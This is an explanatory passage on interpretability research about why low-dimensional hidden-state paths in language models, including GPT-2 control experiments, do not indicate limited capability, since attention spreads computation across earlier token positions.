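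Control experiments by Sarfati and colleagues show why a low-dimensional path does not indicate ability. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights produced nearly straight, parallel paths. Such paths have a PR close to 1, but an untrained model can do nothing useful. In the trained model, random strings of tokens followed a similar path to real text, yet a linear classifier could tell them apart at every layer using differences between the paths rather than their shared shape.

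### How a capable model can have low-dimensional paths

Capacity concerns all the answers a model could give, while a path records only one. Suppose a model 4,096 wide answers 500 questions, and the path of each answer stays within eight directions. If every question uses its own eight, the paths together span 4,000 directions, and a linear readout could use nearly the whole width to distinguish the questions. If all the questions use the same eight, the readout has only those eight to work with. Measuring the dimension of each path separately cannot distinguish these two models, because the paths have the same dimension in both.

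A low-dimensional path can also be an advantage on a single question. When a model is using a fixed method, its activations need to vary only in what changes between steps, such as the current subtotal. The topic, language and goal can stay constant, and subtracting the mean removes them from the measurement. The path then has few dimensions even though each state contains a lot of information.

The newest token's state is also only part of what the model can use, because attention lets each new token draw on information from every earlier position at every layer. After 1,000 tokens, a 32-layer model has produced 32,000 hidden states, but a path at one layer contains only 1,000. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the last token's state does not capture computation spread over many positions, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that one hidden state is not the full state of the system. A model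 can therefore keep intermediate results in earlier tokens while the newest state moves through only a few dimensions.
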